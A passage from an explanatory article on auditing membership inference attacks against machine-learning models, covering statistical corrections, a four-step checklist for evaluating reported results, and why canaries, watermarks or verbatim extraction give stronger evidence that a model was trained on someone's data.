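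One experiment gave a p-value of 0.0075, but this ignored the uncertainty in the baseline, which was itself an estimate. The baseline's standard deviation was 1.3 to 1.56 times that of the chance distribution used for the test. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745. A normal approximation gives nearly the same result, since a ratio of 1.35 reduces a *z* of 2.43 to 2.43/√(1 + 1.35²) ≈ 1.45. The corrected method also failed to detect training on the test questions in models that had deliberately been trained on them, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model was not trained on the test data.

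### Four checks, in order

An auditor can check a reported membership result as follows.

1. *Find out how the non-members were chosen.* The best design splits one collection at random before training. Braun requires that somebody who reads only the text could not guess better than chance which group it came from. A newly written twin of a benchmark can approximate this, as can the held-out part of a training corpus. Das and colleagues recommend models trained on the Pile, a text collection with an official test set, or on random subsets of the DataComp collections. If the developers filtered the training subset, the auditor must filter the non-members by the same rules.
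2. *Run blind baselines.* The auditor should try several kinds of classifier, test them on examples they did not train on, and keep related examples together. On BookMIA, the blind AUROC fell from 91.4% to 80.3% when no author appeared in both the training and test parts. Small samples can also hide a mismatch. With 150 texts in each group, an AUROC varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points, so a result of 50% cannot exclude a modest difference.
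3. *Run the attack on a model that has not seen the data.* This model should have the same design and training procedure as the target, as far as possible. If the attack has an AUROC of 75% on the target and 72% on the control, most of its apparent success has nothing to do with training on these examples.
4. *Report the TPR at a low FPR, with a threshold chosen on separate data.* In Liang and You's last three tests, the gradient-based attacks seemed perfect on the images used to set them up. On new images, thresholds intended to give an FPR of 1% gave between 11% and 43%. Low rates also require many non-members. Even with no false positives, an auditor needs about 3,000 independent non-members to conclude with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

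### Why a good attack is still not proof

These checks support a claim about an attack's average performance on particular models and data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind OpenOOD, argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an owner who accuses a developer needs something else. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without the owner's data, *x*. If $D_0$ is the training set without *x*, *T* is the attack's score, and *S* is the set of scores that lead to an accusation, the relevant error rate is

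$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim\text{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f,x)\in S\big]$$

The false positive rate is the share of training runs without *x* that would still lead to an accusation. For a small classifier, researchers can estimate it by training many models without the example, as LiRA does. An outsider cannot do this for a large commercial model, because the training set is secret and each run is very expensive.

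Measuring an attack's FPR on other non-members does not establish its FPR on a particular example *x*, even if the attack never makes a mistake on the others. Suppose that without training on *x*, a model's loss on *x* is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other non-member is always 1. An attack that labels an example a member whenever the loss is below 0.5 has an FPR of 50% on *x* but 0% on the other non-members.

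Choosing members from just before the training cutoff and non-members from just after it reduces the temporal shift but restricts the test to data from that period. The official cutoff may be inaccurate, and the developer may have collected a particular website's pages much earlier, in which case none of the supposed members were in the training data.

Another proposal is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. This comparison is confounded because a final version usually differs in quality from its drafts, and because publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model never trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Leo Osborne version, because its training data would include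 reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter.

They accept three kinds of evidence instead. The first is a random canary, a meaningless string that the owner draws from a large set and hides in the data before publishing it. The owner later ranks all the possible strings by the model's loss. For any fixed model, at most *k* strings can be among the top *k*. If the model did not train on the canary and the random choice had no other influence on training, then

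$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible strings. With 1,000 strings, a true canary in the top ten gives an FPR of at most 1%, and the owner does not need to train any models.

The second is a watermark. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text also favours those words, which a statistical test can detect. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this works when as little as 5% of the training text has the watermark, but few owners could supply that much of a web-scale training set.

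The third is verbatim extraction, in which a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage. Suppose the owner tries a set of prompts *P*, and *U* is the set of plausible continuations, all about equally likely beforehand. The FPR is then roughly at most |*P*|/|*U*|, which is tiny for a long passage. However, nobody can count *U* exactly, and a famous passage may have reached the model through quotations on other websites. Extraction also works only for data the model has memorised well enough to reproduce.

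The photographer who suspects that a company trained on her pictures could put random canaries in the captions of future uploads. For pictures already online without a canary or watermark, extraction is the only one of the three methods she can still use, unless a court or regulator gives her access to the company's training records.
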